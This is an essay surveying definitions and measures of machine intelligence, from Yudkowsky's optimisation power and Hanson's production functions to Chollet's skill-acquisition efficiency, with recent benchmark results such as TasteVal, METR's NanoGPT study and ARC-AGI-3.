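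Garrabrant's measure satisfies the first five conditions but not the sixth, convex-linearity. If two outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, an action that raises the chance of the better one to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits. Tossing a coin to decide whether to take that action or do nothing gives a 5/8 chance of the better outcome. Under convex-linearity this would score half as much, or 0.10 bits, but it scores 0.05. The drawback of dropping convex-linearity is that only actions have scores, and an action's score can't be calculated from scores for its possible outcomes. Yudkowsky's measure can, at least in principle, be used to work out from a finished house how many bits went into it, but Garrabrant's also requires knowing what the builder's chances were.

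The direction of the divergence also makes a large difference. In MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's version, an action that makes the best outcome certain gets an infinite score, even if that outcome was already 50% likely. With the divergence measured in the opposite direction, the action would score one bit, as it does under Yudkowsky's measure. Garrabrant's idea allows either direction, and other measures of disturbance as well. That leaves more room for an interesting measure than the six conditions did, but choosing one version over another still requires a reason.

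### From optimisation to goal-directedness

MacDermott returned to the subject with three colleagues in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random. This differs from measuring how unlikely an outcome was, but it is close to Yudkowsky's idea that preferences should shorten the description of what happens.

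Suppose someone repeatedly hides cheese at random in the left or right arm of a maze, and a mouse can smell where it is. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts every choice and saves one bit per trial compared with guessing. If it goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the hypothesis saves 0.53 bits per trial. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, but assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict where it will go, so it scores zero.

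Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change these scores. The observer also doesn't have to imagine the world without the mouse, but someone still has to decide which events count as the mouse's choices, so part of Demski's objection remains. The scores measure how consistently a system pursues a goal, which is a poor guide to what it can achieve. For example, a choice between war and peace can't score higher than the maximum for a choice between two arms of a maze, because any choice between two options scores at most one bit.

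## Counting the resources used

An agent's score in bits is the same whether it took a minute or a million years to get its result. Yudkowsky put "efficient" in his definition to account for this difference in time. If two programs find equally good designs for a bridge, but one tests a hundred designs and the other a hundred million, most people would call the first program more intelligent.

Yudkowsky's main example was natural selection, which has optimisation power and breadth. It can exploit any chain of causes that ends in more surviving offspring, but it has to test every variation on real organisms. He quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who said that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. The student reasons about whole classes of designs at once, rather than running quadrillions of imaginary experiments. In *Economic Definition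 of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments. He thinks human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would produce things far superior to anything in biology.

Yudkowsky argues that what a product can do is a poor guide to how intelligent its maker is, since Deep Blue's programmers weren't superhuman chess players. This is his answer to the possible objection that natural selection must be intelligent because it produced people.

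Yudkowsky also wanted to separate intelligence from wealth and force. A superior general can win with fewer troops, but when two equally intelligent opponents fight, the richer one usually wins. Measuring achievement relative to random choices removes some of this advantage, but not the advantage of having a bigger computer to think with. A senior AI researcher once suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this treated the resources a system uses as achievements. He compared it to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said these should count as lines spent.

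### Hanson's production function

Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Hanson replied that this "makes little sense" and recommended what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of inputs. For example, a bakery with one oven might make 100 loaves a day with one baker, 160 with two and 170 with three. The output per baker falls from 100 loaves to 80 and then to 57 because the bakers have to wait for the oven, even though they are as skilled as before.

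A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post made the same point about intelligence, arguing that someone who gives you so much money that you can hardly use more hasn't made you stupider. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky meant the resources needed for the task, so a person who can solve a problem for $5 can still solve it for $5 after receiving a million. That reply covers resources an agent leaves unspent, but it doesn't cover the bakery, which is paying all three bakers.

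Hanson wanted to look at how output changes as each input changes. In the bakery, the second baker adds 60 loaves and the third adds 10. Yudkowsky asked whether dividing extra output by extra input was much less naive than dividing the totals. It is somewhat less naive, because a production function allows the extra output from each added input to change as the bakery grows.

### Forty bits and eighty bits

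Yudkowsky also gave an example that counts against his formula. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation using a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits using two trillion, in the same domain and with the same preferences. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, yet he thought the second was probably much better designed.

Blind search shows how large the difference could be. Someone who tries options at random needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup> tries on average to match a result worth *n* bits:

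- 40 bits: 2<sup>40</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> tries, or about a trillion
- 80 bits: 2<sup>80</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> tries, or about a trillion trillion

If each try takes one operation, the first mind has done no better than we would expect from blind search. The second has used two trillion operations to find something that would take blind search about 600 billion times as many.

Subtracting would work better than dividing in this case. Blind search with two trillion tries should find a result worth about log₂(2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 40.9 bits, so the second mind is 39.1 bits ahead of blind search, while the first is only 0.1 bits ahead.

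But subtraction can mislead too. Suppose the 80 bits come from two separate 40-bit problems, and the second mind finds out as soon as it has solved each one. Blind search then needs about a trillion tries for each problem, or two trillion in total. The second mind has only done the first one's work twice, so the two should score equally, as they do under the ratio. An observer has to know how the problem divides into parts to choose the right formula.

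Yudkowsky accepted that some problems are easier to search than others, but the only absolute measure of easiness he saw was how well random selection would do. Otherwise, how easy a problem is depends on the search method. For example, if the quality of a design improves smoothly in one direction, natural selection moves that way in small steps, while a person can work out the slope and skip ahead.

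The ratio also gives high scores to trivial achievements. A program that sets a single switch correctly with ten operations gets 0.1 bits per operation, which is 2.5 billion times the score of either mind. Taken literally, the formula implies that the program is far more intelligent than they are.

Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He had said "divide" only to have some measure of efficiency, and he called dividing by "total resources" handwaving. He wanted to rank systems by how well they perform with the same resources, and he admitted that this might give only a partial ordering. One mind ranks above another if it does better at every level of resources, but neither ranks higher if one does better with few resources and the other with many.

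A reader of his post gave a reason to expect such cases. A human mind might not work at all with half its computing resources, and ten times as much memory might overwhelm it instead of helping. Two minds can therefore work best with different amounts of computing resources, and comparing them at only one amount won't reveal this.

### When the curves cross

AI researchers have started to measure production functions of the kind Hanson recommended. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes each person and each AI agent by a function relating score to resources used. The resource is usually money, but it can also be time or tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

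METR (2026) estimated such functions for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Each recent 1% improvement had taken roughly 16 hours of human work, which METR valued at $2,500. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, made most of its progress early and ended with an improvement of about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

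METR defines the agent's expenditure horizon as the point where the two curves cross. For Opus 4.8 it was about $3,300, and above that amount, people were better value. Yudkowsky's partial ordering therefore gives no overall ranking of Opus 4.8 and the human contestants on this task.

The crossing point also depends heavily on the price of human effort. If 1% costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The price can even change which of two models has the longer horizon. If 1% costs $2,500, Opus 4.8 is ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose horizon is $2,300, but at $1,000 GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead, with a horizon of $160.

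### Legg and Hutter's case against an efficiency requirement

Legg and Hutter think efficiency doesn't belong in the definition. In *Universal Intelligence* they discuss several definitions that mention limited resources, including Kurzweil's and Wang's, and argue that such a requirement is either superfluous or wrong. If limits on computing resources are unavoidable, every agent has to cope with them, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, somebody might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used so much computation.

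Legg and Hutter give the example of a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. We wouldn't think the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But a rat's brain weighs about two grams and a human's about 1,400, so dividing ability by brain weight would make the rat about 700 times as intelligent.

Legg and Hutter return to the subject when they discuss a test proposed by W. D. Smith. Smith's problems all belong to the class P, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with their size. Legg and Hutter accept this as a practical limit on a test, but not as part of a definition. They argue that if a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

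The claim that a resource requirement is superfluous is the weaker half of their argument. All real agents have limited resources, but one may have a data centre and another a laptop. If both solve the same problems, a measure based only on success will give them the same score, unless the problems penalise slowness or expense.

The rat example is harder to answer because it conflicts with the intuition about the two bridge programs. One way to reconcile them is to separate the resources an agent uses on a problem from what the agent is made of. People count time and failed attempts when they judge intelligence. For example, they think a student who sees the answer in a minute is brighter than one who needs an hour. But they rarely consider how much either student's brain weighs or how much sugar it burned.

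Legg and Hutter can also account for much of the argument from natural selection without requiring efficiency. They point out that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, so an agent that fails a vast number of times before succeeding will score badly. Natural selection's 10<sup>44</sup> experiments are failures of this kind. The two sides disagree mainly about unobserved computation between an agent's actions.

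Suppose a computer could simulate all 10<sup>44</sup> experiments in a second. It could design a wing or an eye almost immediately, by a method that Yudkowsky called unbelievably stupid. Its performance would be brilliant if measured by time, but hopelessly inefficient if measured by number of operations. Anyone competing with this machine would care about what it could do, which favours Legg and Hutter's view. But efficiency would matter to anyone who wanted to predict the effect of changing the hardware. The machine's method would be useless on an ordinary computer, whereas the rat's way of thinking might achieve astonishing things in a brain the size of ours.

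Legg and Hutter say that a key goal of AI is to get the most intelligence from each unit of computation, which treats intelligence and efficiency as separate quantities. Other researchers have preferred to combine the two. Ben Goertzel, for example, included a resource term in a formal measure of intelligence.

### Writing the costs into the goal

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought "efficient" was unnecessary for a different reason. Any resource use that matters can be part of the goal, so an agent that wants to reach the airport cheaply does worse if it hires a helicopter. If the definition covers a wide range of problems, and some of them include resource use in the goal, consistently wasteful agents will score lower without a separate efficiency requirement.

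This has an advantage, because the goal then also determines how much each resource matters. Another commenter observed that the crucial resource isn't always time, and might instead be energy or the boss's nerves. An agent might also solve several problems together, in a way that looks wasteful for any one of them. If the goal includes all these things, nobody has to choose a general rule for weighing one resource against another.

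However, the proposal doesn't help with agents whose goals don't include saving resources. Suppose winning is the only goal of two chess programs, and they play equally well, but one uses a thousand times as much electricity. They get equal scores. An observer who adds saving electricity to their goal is judging them by preferences they don't have. Yudkowsky wanted to measure agents by their own preferences, so he still needs a way to count resources separately.

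A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined a resource as anything that could serve several goals but can't be used for one of them once it has been used up on another. The reader argued that efficiency therefore matters only for intermediate goals. A person who spends too much on a car has less left for everything else, but once all of the person's goals are included, there is nothing else to save for. That is right from the agent's own point of view, but it doesn't give an outsider a way to compare two agents who started with different amounts of resources.

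### Which resources count

An agent can use computation, time, energy, data and money, and using less of one often means using more of another. For example, running a hundred copies of a program in parallel may produce an answer sooner but use more electricity. To combine these resources into one total, someone has to decide how much each is worth relative to the others.

Economists usually count resources using market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this only leaves the problem of valuing resources to hedge funds, and that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid prices. Market prices also can't be used to judge how intelligent a whole economy is, because a more intelligent economy might value everything differently.

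He considered using an agent's own valuations instead. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that an AI that allocates its resources well can't gain by moving a little computing power from one task to another. This gives the AI a kind of internal currency, but only if it does allocate well. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may be that valuable, or the mind may be bad at using its processors.

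Many of the things a mind uses and produces also don't come in interchangeable units. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, it is hard to say how much the writer has used.

With today's AI systems, researchers must also choose whether to include the cost of training a model or count only the cost of running it, since developers pay for the two separately. Suppose two models do the same job equally well. Model A cost $10 million to train and costs $1 per task to run, while Model B cost $1 million to train and costs $4 per task.

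| Costs included | Model A | Model B | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running only | $1 per task | $4 per task | A |
| Training only | $10 million | $1 million | B |
| Both, over 1 million tasks | $11 per task | $5 per task | B |
| Both, over 10 million tasks | $2 per task | $4.10 per task | A |

The totals are equal at three million tasks. If efficiency counts the resources used to build a model as well as those used to run it, a model becomes more efficient when more people use it, which seems to have little to do with intelligence. But leaving out the resources used in building also gives odd results, because a program with the answers built in gets credit for work that someone else did. Yudkowsky once suggested that a measure might include how much earlier thought had gone into a design, but he didn't say how to count it.

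The earlier work behind a person's result is just as hard to count. In the NanoGPT contest, METR found that early improvements cost only about $200 per 1%, mostly because contestants imported techniques that other researchers had already developed. Original changes took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as copied ones. One contestant also estimated that he or she had spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and conversation, which can't be assigned to any particular improvement. A full count would also include the contestants' education and human evolution.

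Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing one resource that suits their purpose. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, counts the player's actions, and Chollet's definition focuses on prior knowledge and experience.

### Comparing AI models and experts by experimental computation

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts the computing time that researchers spend on experiments. It measures how well people and AI models design experiments and interpret the results, using the same eight AI research problems for both, such as selecting training data or adjusting a trained model. The person or model being tested described each experiment to a coding agent instead of writing the code. The agent, which was the same for everyone, ran the experiment and reported back. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

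The human standard came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. The models' scores were averages over six attempts per problem, so the comparison, if anything, favoured people.

The main score is a "compute multiplier", which compares how much chip time a model and the experts need to reach the same result. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Because the result is held fixed, the multiplier avoids dividing a score by the chip time used, which was the problem with bits per operation. For models far from the human level, Jaffe and Sherburn make the comparison in steps, using other models as intermediate standards. They also report the quality of each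 model's final result, regardless of chip time.

| | Compute multiplier | Final result relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Opus 5.5 comes first by either measure, but Fable 5.1 falls from second among these models to last when only the final result counts. The differences between neighbouring models are well within the margin of error, and even Opus 5.5's multiplier has a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

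Estimates of how fast AI is becoming more intelligent depend heavily on whether researchers count the resources used. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final results relative to the experts have doubled only about every 14.6 months. Both figures can be right, because even a small improvement late in a project may take many hours of experiments, so a model that does slightly better overall can save a great deal of time.

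The compute multiplier doesn't include the model's own thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much more between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with the chip, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. The total bill rose by 53%. The extra thinking could be well worth paying for if chips for experiments are scarce, but someone judging by total cost might reasonably call it wasteful.

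The gap between Opus 5.5 and the experts is much wider when counted in money. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour. These figures include the cost of training the model and educating the experts only as far as prices and wages reflect it. On the four problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted results against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people for less money. The curves didn't cross within the budgets they tested, whereas those for Opus 4.8 in the NanoGPT contest did, so Opus 5.5 ranks first on those four problems even under a partial ordering.

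However, all eight problems come from one field and have a clear score that researchers can check quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see the rule, so this doesn't show that people would have done better than the model with the rule hidden. The strongest experts did have a clear advantage over Fable 5.1, because they measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

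### Definitions based on physics

Several proposals from 2026 are attempts to find a resource that every thinking system must use, whatever it is made of. They start from Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat at room temperature. This limit applies to both brains and computers, so energy or erased information might serve as a common measure of resource use.

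Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as

χ = *W* / *I*,

where *W* is the goal-directed physical work that an agent brings about and *I* is the information it irreversibly processes. To find *W*, Fagan subtracts what would have happened if the agent had been passive, so nobody gets credit for watching a landslide.

Fagan says that χ doesn't measure success at tasks, and χ can give strange results. Suppose two engineers each correctly decide to open a floodgate after the same amount of thought, but one dam holds twice as much water. The engineer at the larger dam causes about twice as much work and gets about twice the score. Yudkowsky wanted the efficiency requirement to keep raw force from counting as intelligence, but raw force is in the numerator of χ.

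In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) compares this with two other proposals. Takahashi and Hayashi measure how much structure a system learns, and how much control it has, per joule. Perrier starts from a score for intelligent behaviour and asks how much power the system needs to achieve it. Djordjevic objects that none of these proposals directly measures whether what a system has learned is useful to it, and therefore divides the useful information a system gains by the energy it dissipates while learning.

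In a small example, three agents choose between two actions, and each observation contains one bit that reveals the right action and one that is irrelevant. The first agent learns the rule, the second memorises all four possible observations, and the third remembers only the irrelevant bit. The first two choose correctly every time in training and each gain one useful bit. But the first dissipates 16 units of energy (at Landauer's minimum) and the second 24, so the first is 50% more efficient. The third also uses 16 units but learns nothing useful. When Djordjevic varied the number of irrelevant bits across a thousand environments, the first agent's success rate was 100% and the second's was 54%.

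A fully trained system that has stopped learning gains no new information, so its efficiency by this measure is zero. Djordjevic reports such a system's capability separately, as its average success across a chosen range of environments, rather than concluding that it has no intelligence. This is close to Legg and Hutter's view that efficiency matters but is a different quantity from intelligence. Anyone comparing a trained model with a person then has two numbers and no rule for weighing one against the other, but that may be better than combining them, given the problems with bits per operation.

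## Intelligence as efficient learning: Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In 2019 AI researchers mostly compared machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in the knowledge a task requires, as Deep Blue's programmers did for chess, or by adding more training data. His extreme example is a program that stores a good response to each of a vast number of situations. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data it could play any video game well, but it would fail if the game changed much.

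OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, had some of this weakness. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character at the first attempt.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because a person who plays chess well must have learned the game and could probably have learned many other things. In Deep Blue's case, the programmers did the learning. Chollet thinks a finished program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone writes down a proof. He therefore thinks critics are right not to call a machine intelligent if its designers did all the adapting, even though others complain that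 these critics change their standard whenever a machine masters something new.

### The formula

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it starts with, over a stated range of tasks. In simplified symbols,

intelligence = average over tasks of [*v* × *s* × *G* / (*P* + *E*)],

where *s* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task and *v* is how much the person doing the measuring values it. A system that reaches this level only half the time gets about half the credit. The other three quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long.

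- ***P*, prior knowledge,** is the share of those 1,000 bits that the system has at the start.
- ***E*, experience,** is the relevant information in each step of practice that is still new to the system, added up and divided by 1,000. Information that the system fails to take in counts again the next time it appears. Irrelevant information doesn't count, and neither does anything the system has already learned.
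- ***G*, generalisation difficulty,** is the share of the 1,000 bits that would still be missing if someone combined the system's initial knowledge with the shortest program that handles all the practice perfectly.

For example, a fast learner and a slow learner might both start with 200 of the bits and practise on the same 60 hands, each of which contains another 10 bits. *G* is 0.4 for both. The fast learner takes in all 600 new bits the first time through. The slow learner takes in only 200 each time, so it has to go through the hands three times, and the three rounds contain 600, 400 and 200 bits that are new to it. A third player is a program whose author knew the game and built in 950 bits. It picks up 20 more from two hands, which leaves 30 missing.

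| | *P* | *E* | *G* | *G* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Expert's program | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

All three end up playing equally well. The expert's program needed the least practice but gets by far the lowest score, because its built-in knowledge raises *P* and leaves it with little to work out. If the simplest behaviour that worked during practice is also good enough afterwards, *G* is zero and the task adds nothing to any score.

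Chollet admits that *G* may seem to conflict with the usual preference for simple explanations. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit these examples labels a number "true" if it is positive and "false" otherwise. If the correct label for −0.1 turns out to be "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more information than summarising the past. That is often so, but his example depends on the label he chose for −0.1, since the short rule would have been right if that label had been "false".

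Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the formula serves only as a guide to designing tests. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar prior knowledge and fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach. The most intelligent system is then the one that needs the least experience to reach that level.

### Learning compared with results

Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimisation concerns the results a system can get, whether it learned the ability or its designers built it in. He also counts resources in general, including time and computation, while Chollet's formula counts only information. Chollet says researchers could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk, but he thought in 2019 that information was the most useful to include for making progress in AI.

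A language model such as GPT-4.5, which answers without first reasoning at length, does well by Yudkowsky's definition and badly by Chollet's. It can translate, write programs and explain tax law within seconds. But it learned from an enormous amount of text, and models of this kind still did poorly on Chollet's first set of puzzles in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People solve those puzzles in about 30 seconds on average. The model's advantage under Yudkowsky's definition would shrink if efficiency included the resources used in training. A young child does well by Chollet's definition and badly by Yudkowsky's.

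*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet could agree, since he says he wants a definition that guides research usefully and isn't offering the one true definition. His definition guides research better than Yudkowsky's because researchers can build tests around it, but it is less useful for judging what a finished system could do to the world.

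### From puzzles to games

Chollet published the first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), with his paper. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. To solve a puzzle, the test-taker has to construct the whole output for a new input, choosing the correct grid size and the correct colour for every cell.

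The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help. Chollet also tried to make the puzzles require only knowledge that people have from birth. He relied on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows.

Two later versions came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop.

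| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out a rule from pairs of grids | The same, with several steps or rules combined | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions or a stated goal |
| Time people need | About 30 seconds | About 300 seconds | A few minutes for most games |
| Evidence that people can do it | At least one of three high-IQ people solved each puzzle | Trials with over 400 untrained people | At least two of ten people finished each game |
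| Score | Share of puzzles solved | Share of puzzles solved | Number of actions compared with people |

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people finished each game on first contact, not that a typical person would finish them all.

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019, when he listed the weaknesses of his first test. He thought a more direct measure of intelligence would let test-takers try out their ideas and would count how much feedback they needed.

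### Why ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

*ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a player uses data, time and computation and takes risks, but it measures all of these by the number of actions. It gives three reasons. A player who blindly tries everything uses many actions, so the count penalises brute force. Fewer actions also mean less data and less exposure to danger. The foundation can also count a person's actions and a machine's in the same way, which would be hard to do with computation.

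The choice also fits Chollet's formula because each action is a chance to learn about the game. The number of actions is therefore a rough substitute for *E*, although it also includes the moves a player makes after working out what to do.

If the human standard for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. Taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. The standard comes from a player near the middle of those who finished the level, such as the third best of four or five. A cap on the credit for beating the standard prevents one lucky exploit from distorting the result. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a game with five levels, a machine that matches the human standard on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

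### The scores in 2026

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for years. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5%. The leading models now solve nearly all of it. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was faster. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

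The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for such a capable model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the game) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The full test cost about $26,000 with the first harness and $19,000 with the second. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

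With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these two features improved GPT-5.6's scores. Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon had reached 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%.

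*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit, because remembering one's earlier reasoning doesn't reveal the rules of a new game. It would be different if someone had written strategies for ARC-AGI-3 into the harness. One specially built harness raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. But human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people.

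### Can developers still buy a high score?

Chollet designed ARC so that developers couldn't get a good result just by adding training data, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes a way around this for the first two versions. Developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles are no longer very new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. ARC's files represent colours by numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours in its reasoning although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

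The foundation responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. This makes preparation less useful, and Astra's results are good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly. But the score still doesn't include *P*. In 2019, Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive prior knowledge than it assumes. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude today's leading models, which were trained on a large part of what people have written.

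Chollet's formula counts only relevant knowledge. For coloured grids, that excludes facts such as tax law but includes any general ways of solving puzzles that a model may have learned from its training. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a model can't become skilled at a new game despite all its preparation, while a high score shows that it can but doesn't measure how much preparation it needed.

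High scores don't always require much computation. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training it from scratch and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. However, its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model and trained it on ARC data. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

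This result casts doubt on Chollet's speculation that a machine able to solve ARC as well as people could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations. He had warned that unintelligent shortcuts might prove him wrong. Cognizant's specialised model gets most of the way to human performance on ARC-AGI-1 without any such breadth. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that solves one of these puzzles has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases.

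### Human knowledge in the tasks

Even a perfect version of ARC would favour minds that start with roughly human assumptions. Chollet gives an example of how much such assumptions matter. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest possible rules. A test made up of longest-route problems would make people look much less intelligent.

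Chollet replies that every learner needs some assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, and that every test favours some assumptions over others. He thinks it is better to list them and use the ones people share. He also thinks human tasks are the only range of tasks that researchers can yet assess meaningfully. But he concedes that psychologists don't know exactly what people are born knowing, and that ARC may not capture it well.

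His reply is convincing if the aim is to compare machines with people, but it means giving up the neutral scale that Yudkowsky wanted. A machine that learned quickly from smells or radio signals but had no concept of an object might fail every ARC task, and Chollet could conclude only that it lacked human-like intelligence.

### Actions, thinking and money

Counting actions does not measure how much a player thinks. A player who thinks for a year before making ten moves gets the same score as one who makes the same moves in a minute. This suits situations where a wrong move is dangerous and there is plenty of time to plan, but not those where a quick answer matters more than a perfect one.

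The foundation addresses this by reporting cost separately. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Entries in the ARC-AGI-2 competition could also spend no more than $50 on computing to solve 120 puzzles.

More reasoning can reduce the total cost. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls to the model. In Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks, however, extra reasoning raised the total cost by about half. Because the effect on cost varies, readers need both the score and the cost.

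### Where on the learning curve to measure

Learning efficiency can also change as a learner improves. Suppose Ana needs 10 practice games to reach a 60% win rate and 100 to reach 80%, while Ben needs 30 and 50. Ana is the more efficient learner if the standard is 60%, but Ben is more efficient if it is 80%.

Chollet replies that a comparison has to specify the skill level in advance. He also offers a version of the formula that uses the highest skill each system can reach, but he warns against comparing the efficiency of systems that reach very different levels. Fixing the level makes the comparison clear but doesn't establish which level is right. For a job that requires an 80% success rate, Ben's result is the relevant one, but without such a purpose the choice of level is arbitrary.

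ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids the problem by scoring each level of a game separately, so researchers can see whether a machine starts slowly or gets stuck later. The total still depends on the weights, which favour players who do well at the end. Reporting the whole curve would be more informative, though it gives no overall winner when two curves cross, as Ana's and Ben's do.

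## Universal intelligence: Legg and Hutter's formal definition

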